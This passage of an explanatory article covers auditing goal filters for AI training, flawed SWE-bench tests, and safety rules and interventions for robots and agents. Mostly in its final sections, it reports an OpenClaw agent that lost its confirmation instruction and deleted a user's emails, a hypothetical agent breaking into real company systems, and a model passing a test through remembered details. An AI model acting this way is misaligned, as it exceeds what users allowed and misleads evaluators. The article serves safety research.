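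Lost coverage can differ from the rejection rate because it is measured over distinct goals rather than proposals. Towers might make up a fifth of the good goals the generator can express, even though it seldom proposes one. If the filter always gives the same verdict on the same goal, and the rejection rates for proposals also hold for the distinct goals of each kind, it removes 95 per cent of the towers and 4 per cent of the other good goals, or about 22 per cent of all good goals (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.04).

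Such losses are probably common, because people tend to build and test filters with typical examples. They can also last, because a filter that accepts only goals the solver sometimes achieves will keep rejecting towers if the solver never practises them and so keeps failing.

### An audit procedure

To find both kinds of error, designers need to check some of the goals that pass and some that don't. A reasonable audit would go as follows:

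1. Save every proposal with the filter's verdict, the reason for it and the version of the generator that made it.
2. Sort the goals by type, such as single blocks, towers and goals near the table's edge. Keep a category for anything that doesn't fit.
3. Draw a fixed number of passed goals and a fixed number of rejected goals from each type. A simple random sample of 200 proposals would contain only about two towers.
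4. Have people, or a slower and more reliable test, judge these goals without knowing the filter's verdict. Include some goals whose status is already certain, to measure the judges' own mistakes.
5. Weight the results by how many passed and rejected goals of each type there were, and report the error rates for each type as well as the total.
6. Repeat the audit as the generator changes, especially when the mix of types or the rejection rate shifts. Include extra goals from among those that earned the generator the most.

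The results give estimates of c and r. Let P and R be the numbers of passed and rejected goals, and let y and x be the shares of each that the audit finds to be bad. Then

c = Rx / (Rx + Py)

r = R(1 − x) / [ R(1 − x) + P(1 − y) ].

The figures in the first table give R = 950, x = 0.5, P = 9,050 and y = 0.0028, and these values recover c = 0.95 and r = 0.05.

The catch rate is hard to estimate when few bad goals pass. An audit of 200 passed goals from that table would find no bad ones about 57 per cent of the time. As a rule of thumb, if an audit of n goals finds no bad ones, the true share of bad goals is probably below 3/n, which here is 1.5 per cent. That would be up to 136 of the 9,050 passed goals, so the catch rate could be between 78 and 100 per cent.

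### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a benchmark for AI programmers released in 2023, provides a well-documented case of faulty success tests. It measures models rather than training them, but each of its tasks has a description and a success test, and people filtered the tasks. The tasks are based on problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, then writes its own fix. Hidden tests taken from the original human fix determine whether it has succeeded.

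Many of these tests were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, three to a task. They rated how vague each task's description was and how likely its tests were to reject a valid solution. A task was removed if any of its three reviewers found a serious problem, which eliminated 68.3 per cent of them. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks.

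Letting any reviewer remove a task favours precision over coverage. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that three reviewers work independently, and each notices a flaw 70 per cent of the time and wrongly objects to 10 per cent of good tasks. All three will miss a flaw only 2.7 per cent of the time, but together they will remove 27 per cent of good tasks. OpenAI accepted this loss of good tasks and described the filtering as probably "overzealous".

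Filtering removed a larger share of long tasks than short ones. Reviewers estimated that about 22 per cent of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. Only 45 of the final 500 were in this group, although OpenAI included as many of them as it could. From these figures, roughly 12 per cent of the long tasks were kept, compared with 37 per cent of the short ones. Long tasks may have had more real flaws, so it isn't clear how many of these rejections were mistakes.

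Flawed tasks also got through. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. They estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the whole benchmark was flawed. Their research group, Epoch AI, still gives this estimate on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

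The true figure appears to be higher. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. A second team rechecked any flaw they reported. They found serious problems in 59.4 per cent of these tasks:

- In 35.5 per cent, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One task asked for a program to read Python's type hints, but the tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned. A solution that used any other name failed.
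- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One original fix had dealt with three problems in a mathematical function. The description covered one of them and the tests covered all three.
- The other 5.1 per cent had various other problems.

That comes to about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, even if the 362 tasks outside the audit are all sound. Three developers had reviewed each of these tasks in 2024, and none had raised a serious objection. An unfair test is probably easier to notice once good solutions have failed it, and in 2024 the models were too weak for their failures to be much evidence that a test was unfair.

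A solver's success doesn't show that a test is fair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the Django project's history. A filter that keeps any task the solver sometimes completes would have kept this one, and training on it would have rewarded the model for remembering the parameter.

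Tests can be too lenient as well as too strict. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers of three of these projects review 296 AI-written fixes without telling them who had written each one. They would have accepted only about half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some of their objections concerned style, so some of the rejected fixes may have worked. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human fixes that the projects had adopted, and METR adjusted its results for this. The human fixes served the same purpose as the goals of known status in step 4 of the audit.

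METR also checked 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one task. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed. A test can also be unfair even if the fixes it rejected were wrong for other reasons. With so few tasks, one error in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19 per cent.

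OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 to be. OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken. The detailed reviews covered only flagged tasks, so this estimate leaves out any flaws that the filter missed. In a comment on the post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a reader who had audited the whole set reported that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's figure also includes tasks whose tests accept incomplete solutions, which may explain some of the difference.

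*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every published coding leaderboard should come with an audit trail containing the audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. Most of this would be just as useful for tasks that a model trains on.

### How low precision and low coverage affect learning

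In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) tested which kind of error does more harm to the solver. Their agent, IMAGINE, invents some of its own goals.

The agent lives in a simple two-dimensional world with three objects in each scene. It can move around, grasp objects, make animals grow by bringing them food or water, and make plants grow by bringing them water. A small grammar describes 256 achievable goals, such as "go bottom left", "grasp red cat" and "grow green animal". The researchers set aside 64 goals for testing, including all the goals about growing plants.

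A program acting as a caregiver puts the objects needed for the agent's chosen goal into the scene. At the end of each episode, it describes what the agent has achieved, but never mentions a test goal. The agent adds each description to its known goals and uses the descriptions to train its own success test, which it can also apply to goals the caregiver has never described.

The agent invents goals by finding known sentences that differ by only one word and treating the two words as interchangeable. If it knows "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it can turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". The rule also produces impossible goals, such as "grow red lamp", and meaningless ones, such as "go bottom top".

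Once the agent has discovered every training goal, the rule gives 136 new sentences. Fifty-six of these are test goals, which is 87.5 per cent of the test set. The rule can't produce the other eight test goals because they contain the word "flower", which the agent has never encountered. The remaining 80 sentences are impossible or meaningless. The paper's supplement gives the precision as 45 per cent, although 56 out of 136 is 41 per cent. When imagination is on, the agent chooses half of its goals from the known ones, so a little over 70 per cent of its chosen goals are achievable.

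Colas and colleagues compared this rule with four others and with an agent that invented no goals. Coverage here is the share of test goals that the agent invents, and precision is the share of invented goals that are achievable.

| Condition | Invented goals | Coverage | Precision | Success on test goals, compared with inventing none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | All word swaps | 87.5% | 45% | Significantly better |
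| Low coverage | A random half of the word swaps | 44% | 45% | Significantly better |
| Low precision | All word swaps, plus a random string of words for each bad one | 87.5% | about 26% | No significant difference |
| Oracle | Exactly the 64 test goals | 100% | 100% | About the same as standard |
| Random | Random strings of words | near 0 | near 0 | No significant difference |

(The 26 per cent follows from the supplement's description: doubling the 80 bad sentences to 160 leaves 56 good goals out of 216.)

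The agent succeeded at 51 per cent of the test goals on average without invented goals, and at 76 per cent with the standard rule. Much of what it had to learn concerned plants. At first it brought them food and water equally often, as it had learned to do for animals. Its success test rewarded it only when the plant grew, so practising the invented goals taught it to bring water more often.

The low-coverage agent did well because what it learned carried over to goals it had not invented. It was about as good at growing the plants missing from its invented goals as those included, and better at both than an agent that invented no goals. But the researchers removed goals at random, so some goals about plants always remained. A filter that rejected every goal about plants would also reduce coverage, but it would leave the agent no similar goals to learn from. So the result gives little reason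 to ignore a filter that rejects nearly all towers.

The low-precision result suggests that adding bad goals can do more harm than removing half of the good ones. The evidence is limited, since each condition had only ten runs and a nonsignificant difference doesn't prove that there was no benefit. The kind of bad goal may also matter. The standard agent did as well as the oracle even though more than half of its invented goals were bad, but the gain was no longer significant when 80 random strings were added. A random string may teach the agent nothing, whereas "Grow red lamp" at least makes it carry supplies to an object.

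All the heuristics for inventing goals, including the low-precision one, significantly increased exploration, which the researchers measured by counting meaningful interactions related to the test goals. However, the low-precision and random agents had fewer interactions related to the training goals than the agent that invented no goals, because they spent some of their time on meaningless goals. The researchers also counted attempts to feed furniture or supplies, which never work. The oracle did not increase these attempts because it never invents an impossible goal. Impossible goals can thus make an agent try more things without making it better at the goals people want it to achieve.

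### Success coverage

Checking a filter's decisions doesn't show what the solver has learned. Castanet and colleagues, who developed Stein Variational Goal Generation to keep training goals at medium difficulty, evaluate the solver by its success coverage. This is its average probability of success over all achievable goals:

S(π) = (1 / Vol(G*)) ∫ P(π achieves g) dg,

where π is the solver's policy, G* is the set of achievable goals, Vol(G*) is its volume, and the integral runs over G*. If designers also exclude unacceptable goals, they can replace G* with V, the set of goals that are both achievable and acceptable.

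The solver can't attempt infinitely many goals, so Castanet and colleagues divide the achievable region into a regular grid, draw 30 goals at random from each cell, and average the results. The test therefore includes areas the generator rarely chooses. If a generator covered the whole region but the solver failed at most of it, coverage would be high and success coverage low. The low-coverage IMAGINE agent showed the opposite pattern, since it succeeded at goals it had never practised.

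As with coverage, someone has to know which goals are achievable. This is easy in a maze but not on the block table. If half of the test goals are impossible, a perfect solver will score only 50 per cent.

Testing the solver only on goals that pass the filter hides the filter's mistakes. If the filter wrongly removes a fifth of the good goals, and the solver succeeds at 90 per cent of the rest but only 10 per cent of those removed, its success coverage is 74 per cent, but a test using only the goals that pass would show 90 per cent.

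When the full set is unknown, designers can write a separate set of test goals by hand, as OpenAI did for the block table, and report the results for each type. They can also add good goals that the audit finds among the rejected ones. This is easiest with a generator such as Alice, which has already reached each rejected goal, so the auditors only have to decide whether the goal is acceptable.

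## Keeping unsafe goals out of training

Alice has already reached every goal that a filter rejects. This helps an auditor, but it is bad for safety. If she pushes a block off the table, the filter can stop Bob from practising the same thing, but it acts too late to prevent her push.

### Checking before or after the event

If a generator outputs goals as coordinates or sentences, a program can reject an unsafe one, such as "put the block on the floor", before the robot moves. When the goal is whatever state the generator has reached, the program can check it only after the generator has acted.

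Trying an unsafe goal before it is filtered out hardly matters in a resettable simulator, where a fallen block wastes a little computing time and the next episode starts with a tidy table. It matters a great deal on a physical robot, because a reset can't undo a broken glass or an injured hand. Live computer systems are similar, since an agent may have sent an email or deleted a file before anyone decides that it shouldn't have.

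Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, call this problem selective discovery, where a search must find good results without ever trying catastrophic ones. They suggest a simple test, in which an algorithm has to find as many new policies as possible without ever running one that crashes into a wall. Filtering finished attempts fails this test because it detects a crash only after it has happened. In 2020 open-ended search in the real world was too expensive to be practical, so they expected most near-term accidents to come from moving agents out of simulation. Since then, researchers have used generators to set tasks for physical robots and for agents on the open web.

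*Towards Internet-Scale Training For Agents* (Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to filter websites before agents open a browser. A language model received only a website's address and either proposed a task for the site or marked it as unsuitable. It kept 150,000 of a million sites. The researchers tested several models as filters on 50 safe and 50 unsafe sites. Llama 3.1 70B caught all the unsafe sites but also rejected 15 safe ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro missed one unsafe site and rejected two safe ones, while human annotators missed eight unsafe sites and rejected 17 safe ones.

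Trabucco and colleagues reasonably care most about the unsafe sites that a filter misses, and they consider Llama good enough. But a filter that catches all 50 unsafe sites in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 6 per cent. If 800,000 of the million sites were unsafe, a filter with that miss rate would let 48,000 through. An early check also has less information than a later one, because a site's address reveals little about what an agent might do there.

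### Where to put a safety rule

Designers can put a safety rule in four places. On the block table, a rule against blocks on the floor could take these forms:

| Place | Form of the rule | What it prevents | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal space | No coordinates beyond the table's edge | Any proposal of a floor goal | Dangers that nobody foresaw, and falls on the way to permitted goals |
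| Generator's reward | A penalty for floor goals | Frequent floor goals, once the generator has learned | Early floor goals, and any that earn more than the penalty |
| Filter before execution | A check on each proposal | Attempts at goals that the filter recognises as bad | Bad goals that it misjudges |
| Limits on actions | The arm stops when a block nears the edge | Falls during any task | Harm that involves only permitted movements |

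If the generator acts in the world, as Alice does, only limits on actions can prevent the first accident, and only if they apply to the generator as well as the solver. The other rules affect only what the generator does later or what the solver attempts.

A penalty, such as OpenAI's 3-point penalty for goals outside the placement area, discourages bad goals but still permits them. A larger penalty helps, but it may no longer be large enough if the other rewards change. Suppose the generator earns 5 points when the solver fails and loses 5 for a floor goal, so that a floor goal never earns more than 0 points overall. If the designers later add a 2-point bonus for novelty, a novel floor goal that the solver always fails earns 2 points, which is more than a familiar goal that the solver has mastered. Excluding floor goals would need no such adjustment, because the generator can't earn points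 from an excluded goal.

A generator also learns about a penalty by incurring it. This is a normal part of training in a simulator, but on a real table a block falls each time. Penalties therefore suit goals that are merely undesirable, such as those the camera can't see, better than goals that could hurt someone.

### Written rules for robots

Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, describe a system in which a language model set tasks for real robots. Over seven months, 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts in four office buildings, with one person usually supervising three to five robots. Each attempt went as follows:

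1. The robot drove to a place with some objects, and a model that can interpret images described the scene.
2. A language model proposed tasks. Its prompt included the designers' rules, which the paper calls a robot constitution.
3. A language model with the same rules in its prompt either rejected each task or assigned it to a simple picking program, a learned policy or a human operator working by remote control.
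4. The system picked one of the accepted tasks at random, and the robot attempted it.

The rules begin with a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, then forbid tasks that involve people, animals, sharp objects or electrical equipment. Others forbid tasks that require two arms or lifting anything heavier than a book. These last two are mainly about what the robot can do, so the system checks together whether a task is achievable and whether it is acceptable.

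Ahn and colleagues labelled 259 proposals from 64 scenes and judged 228 of them (88 per cent) safe and feasible. The filter passed 214, of which 200 (93 per cent) were good. It missed nearly half the bad tasks (14 of 31) and wrongly rejected 28 good ones. All 14 missed tasks were meant for human operators, for whom the prompt asked for complex and creative tasks. The operators refused to do them.

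In a harder test, the researchers set up five scenes containing things the robot should not touch, such as knives, people and lifelike toy animals. They varied whether the generator and the filter had the rules. The table shows how many of the tasks left after filtering were safe and feasible.

| Generator's instructions | No filter | Filter without the rules | Filter with the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
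| Propose unsafe tasks | 13 of 49 | 11 of 43 | 13 of 15 |
| Propose tasks, with no rules | 9 of 50 | 5 of 34 | 8 of 14 |
| Propose tasks that obey the rules | 35 of 50 | 26 of 39 | 25 of 30 |

With the rules only in the generator's prompt, 70 per cent of the tasks were good, which gave 35 good tasks. With the rules only in the filter, 57 per cent were good, but only eight good tasks were left to practise, because a filter can't create good tasks when the generator proposes few. Using the rules in both places gave 83 per cent and 25 good tasks.

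The filter that was given the rules caught 34 of 36 bad tasks from the generator that was trying to be unsafe, but only 10 of 15 from the generator that was also given the rules. The rules had probably already removed the obvious violations, leaving those that a language model doesn't recognise. If so, the filter is less independent as a second check than it looks. However, the numbers are small, and all the tasks came from five scenes.

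This seems to be the closest anyone has come to comparing restriction in advance with filtering, but the comparison is weak. The rules in the generator's prompt didn't reliably restrict what it proposed, since 15 of its 50 tasks were still bad. The researchers also counted bad proposals rather than accidents. No published study appears to have compared the two approaches on safety outcomes such as injuries or damage.

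Ahn and colleagues used other safeguards besides the rules. The robots stopped if the force on a joint passed a limit, and each had an emergency stop button. A person had to keep every robot in sight unless barriers enclosed the work area. Staff also removed dangerous objects, such as knives, from the rooms. This restricted the goal space too, and firmly, because a robot can't pick up an absent object whatever its prompt.

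A short handwritten list can't cover every danger in an office or a kitchen. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) therefore generates rules from examples. Given a photograph of an ordinary room, one model suggests a hazard, such as a small child beside the robot, and another model adds it to the picture. The first model then writes good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules that would exclude the bad ones. This produces dangerous situations that nobody could responsibly stage. The researchers also used hospital reports of injuries.

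Such rules are hard to write because they depend on context. Picking up a chainsaw may be sensible for a demolition robot, but not for a butler clearing the dining table. Sermanet and colleagues use a program to revise the rules to account for context, which raised one generated set's agreement with the benchmark's answers from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. A model using the best generated rules agreed with 84.3 per cent of the answers, more than with handwritten rules. The benchmark tests judgements about instructions, which is useful for a filter but doesn't show how often a robot would cause harm.

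They also found a trade-off in rule length. Short, general rules depended more on the model's good judgement, while long, detailed rules were more robust when the underlying model was adversarial or compromised.

### Stepping in before an accident

Limits on actions can protect people and equipment even when nobody has restricted the goals. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) use a program called the teacher, which has a set of interventions. Each intervention consists of some trigger states and a way of moving the solver from them to a safe state.

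Let D be the set of unsafe states and Dᵢ the trigger states of intervention i. The solver stays safe throughout training if

- D ⊆ Dᵢ, so that every unsafe state is also a trigger state, and
- P(s′ | s, a) = 0 for every action a, every s outside Dᵢ and every s′ in D, so that no single step leads from an untriggered state straight to an accident.

On the block table, the trigger states could be those with a block in the outer 5 centimetres. This works if the arm can move a block only 2 centimetres per step and the teacher can always pull the block back, but not if the arm can flick a block across the whole strip between checks.

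The teacher doesn't need to know how to do the task, but it must keep the solver from relying on rescue, because the interventions end with training. Turchetta and colleagues therefore limit the expected number of rescues per attempt to τᵢ and the expected number of accidents to κᵢ. If the final policy respects both limits and τᵢ + κᵢ ≤ κ, its expected number of accidents without the teacher is at most κ. This limits only the average, so κ = 0.1 would permit an accident in one attempt out of ten.

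The teacher also learns when to use each intervention, by training one student after another and comparing the results. In one experiment, the student had to land a simulated spacecraft on a flat pad surrounded by rough ground that the student couldn't see. One intervention kept the spacecraft within a narrow funnel above the pad, and the other kept it within a wide one. The learned curriculum started with the narrow funnel and then switched to the wide one. The table gives averages over ten students.

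| Training | Accidents during training | Success afterwards | Accidents afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No interventions | 1,228.8 | 90.1% | 7.9% |
| Narrow funnel only | 1.0 | 72.4% | 30.0% |
| Wide funnel only | 3.4 | 81.4% | 17.6% |
| Learned curriculum | 1.6 | 88.4% | 10.5% |

The curriculum prevented nearly all the training accidents and reduced success only slightly. A few accidents remained because these interventions did not fully meet the safety condition. The narrow funnel was safest during training, but it produced the policy that crashed most often afterwards, because its students never experienced large parts of the environment. A very strict goal space could likewise keep a solver away from danger during training and leave it unprepared for danger later.

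A goal generator can also account for risk. Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025) show in *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that an ordinary curriculum method can put goals in dangerous places. In their maze, a hazardous area lies between the start and the target. The ordinary method moves its goals gradually towards the target, so it places many of them inside the hazard, where the solver can easily reach them and earn high rewards.

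Their own generator chooses a goal x only if the solver's expected return V_r(x) is high enough and its expected cost V_c(x), which measures contact with hazards, is low enough. It starts with low-cost goals, turns to high-return ones once the solver behaves safely, and then moves towards the target. In their experiments it violated the safety limit less during training than the other curriculum methods they tried. Because the cost depends on how the solver currently behaves, the generator can postpone a goal and return to it later, which a fixed exclusion can't do. But it estimates costs from the solver's attempts, so it may not identify a dangerous place until the solver has come into contact with hazards there.

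### Training near the edge of the safe region

Another approach is to seek out situations that might be unsafe, so that the solver learns to handle them. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, start with a policy produced by ordinary training. A neural network compresses each image of the environment into a short list of numbers, z, which is a point in a latent space where similar situations lie close together.

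The method then draws two boundaries in that space, each of the form

B(z) = w · z + b,

where B(z) ≥ 0 marks the safe side and w and b are learned from 1,000 recorded runs. One boundary is strict and encloses only situations from which the policy is very likely to stay safe. The other is more generous and encloses the first. Prashant and Easwaran call the situations between them "tentatively unsafe", and the solver trains further on these.

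If a simulator allows it, an expert can place the solver directly in such a situation. Otherwise, the program picks ordinary starting states from which earlier runs reached the region between the boundaries.

The experiments tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot and on the standard problem of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The table gives lower and upper bounds on the probability that a run breaks the safety rule.

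| Training | Four-legged robot | Pole on a cart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary first phase only | 11–41% | 21–48% |
| Then more ordinary training | 20–45% | 21–43% |
| Then an earlier adversarial curriculum | 9–24% | 10–19% |
| Then training on tentatively unsafe situations | 9–18% | 10–15% |

Designers can judge the policy's risk more precisely from the narrower ranges, and the lower upper bounds are encouraging. But a policy that may break the rule in 18 per cent of runs is far from safe enough to work among people. The bounds also assume that situations will have the same distribution in use as in training. And the solver has to encounter unsafe situations to learn, so the method should be used in a simulator or with reliable limits on actions.

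### Can anyone vet goals that nobody foresaw?

These methods all assume that someone can define what counts as unsafe. Researchers disagree about how far that is possible in open-ended systems, which keep producing new goals, behaviours or inventions without a fixed objective.

The argument for leaving goals unrestricted is that generating them automatically is meant to produce surprises. Ecoffet and colleagues note that for many years researchers couldn't tell how useful deep neural networks would become, and that evolution produced human intelligence while selecting only for survival and reproduction. A committee that approved only goals with a foreseeable benefit would probably have rejected the early steps towards both. They compare a society that lets scientists study and publish anything, which may include a method for making weapons, with one whose central agency controls all research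 and which may discover very little.

The case for caution is that nobody can vet what nobody can predict. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, define an open-ended system partly by its novelty. If an observer stops learning at time t, some later products will always be harder to predict than earlier ones. Let h(A) be the harm that a product A causes and Mₜ what the observer knows at time t. The estimated risk is then

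Rₜ(A) = E[ h(A) | Mₜ ],

and the observer accepts A if this is at most some limit ε. A product can pass while a later and stranger one exceeds the limit, so a single safety test before deployment isn't enough.

I think this argument is right about one-time tests but doesn't show that vetting is impossible. Novel products are hard to predict but not necessarily harmful. A generator limited to coordinates on the tabletop could keep producing unexpected goals for years without ever proposing one on the floor. A filter can also judge each goal after it appears, so it doesn't need to predict it. The main difficulty is that the filter may misjudge new kinds of goals. The rule "no block below the table's surface" should work for any arrangement, but a language model asked to reject dangerous tasks may fail on unfamiliar ones. AutoRT's filter missed nearly half the bad tasks even in ordinary offices.

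Sheth and colleagues also argue that safety, speed and novelty form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two makes the third worse. This is plausible as a rule of thumb, but they support it with examples rather than measurements. AutoRT's rules raised the number of good proposals from 9 to 35 out of 50 without an extra processing step, but that test did not measure the rules' effect on novelty.

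To reduce the risk, they suggest keeping exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe, limiting how much each product can differ from the last, and confining consequential actions to a sandbox. One objection is that such limits will either fail or remove the benefits of open-endedness. They reply that they don't want to restrict open-ended research broadly, and that art and games can have more freedom than robotics or medicine. Another objection is that open-ended methods improve safety by finding weaknesses in other systems. They agree, but add that the same methods can produce failures outside anything the designers have tested.

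Ecoffet and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether people can steer an open-ended process after the fact. Breeders made foxes tame in about 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage and did nothing about the problem they were meant to solve. The paper makes few confident recommendations and mostly proposes experiments, such as running the same search many times from one starting point to see how far the results diverge.

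### Acceptable goals and unacceptable means

Restricting goals cannot make the solver's behaviour safe, because a goal specifies how an attempt should end but not how the solver should get there. "Clear the table" is an acceptable goal, but a robot arm can achieve it by sweeping everything onto the floor. A failed attempt can also do harm. *SafeArena* (2025), a benchmark for agents that use websites, gives the example of an agent that sends an email to the wrong person.

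Sheth and colleagues describe an agent built with OpenClaw, a system for running AI agents on a user's own accounts. The user had told the agent to ask for confirmation before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software shortened the record of the conversation and dropped that instruction. The agent continued its task and began deleting the user's emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. The task itself gave no grounds for a filter to reject it, and the safety rule was stored where the system could lose it.

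A security test could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose an agent has the acceptable task of breaking into a practice network, but a set-up mistake gives the agent internet access. If it ignores signs that its surroundings are real, it may break into a real company's computers.

Designers can write rules about how an agent reaches a goal as well as about the goal itself. Prashant and Easwaran label whole runs as safe or unsafe, so a rule can cover properties such as a vehicle's average speed, which can't be determined from a single state. Such a rule can keep bad runs from counting as successes, but a program can't label a run until at least part of it has happened. On a real robot, designers still need limits that stop a dangerous movement before it finishes.
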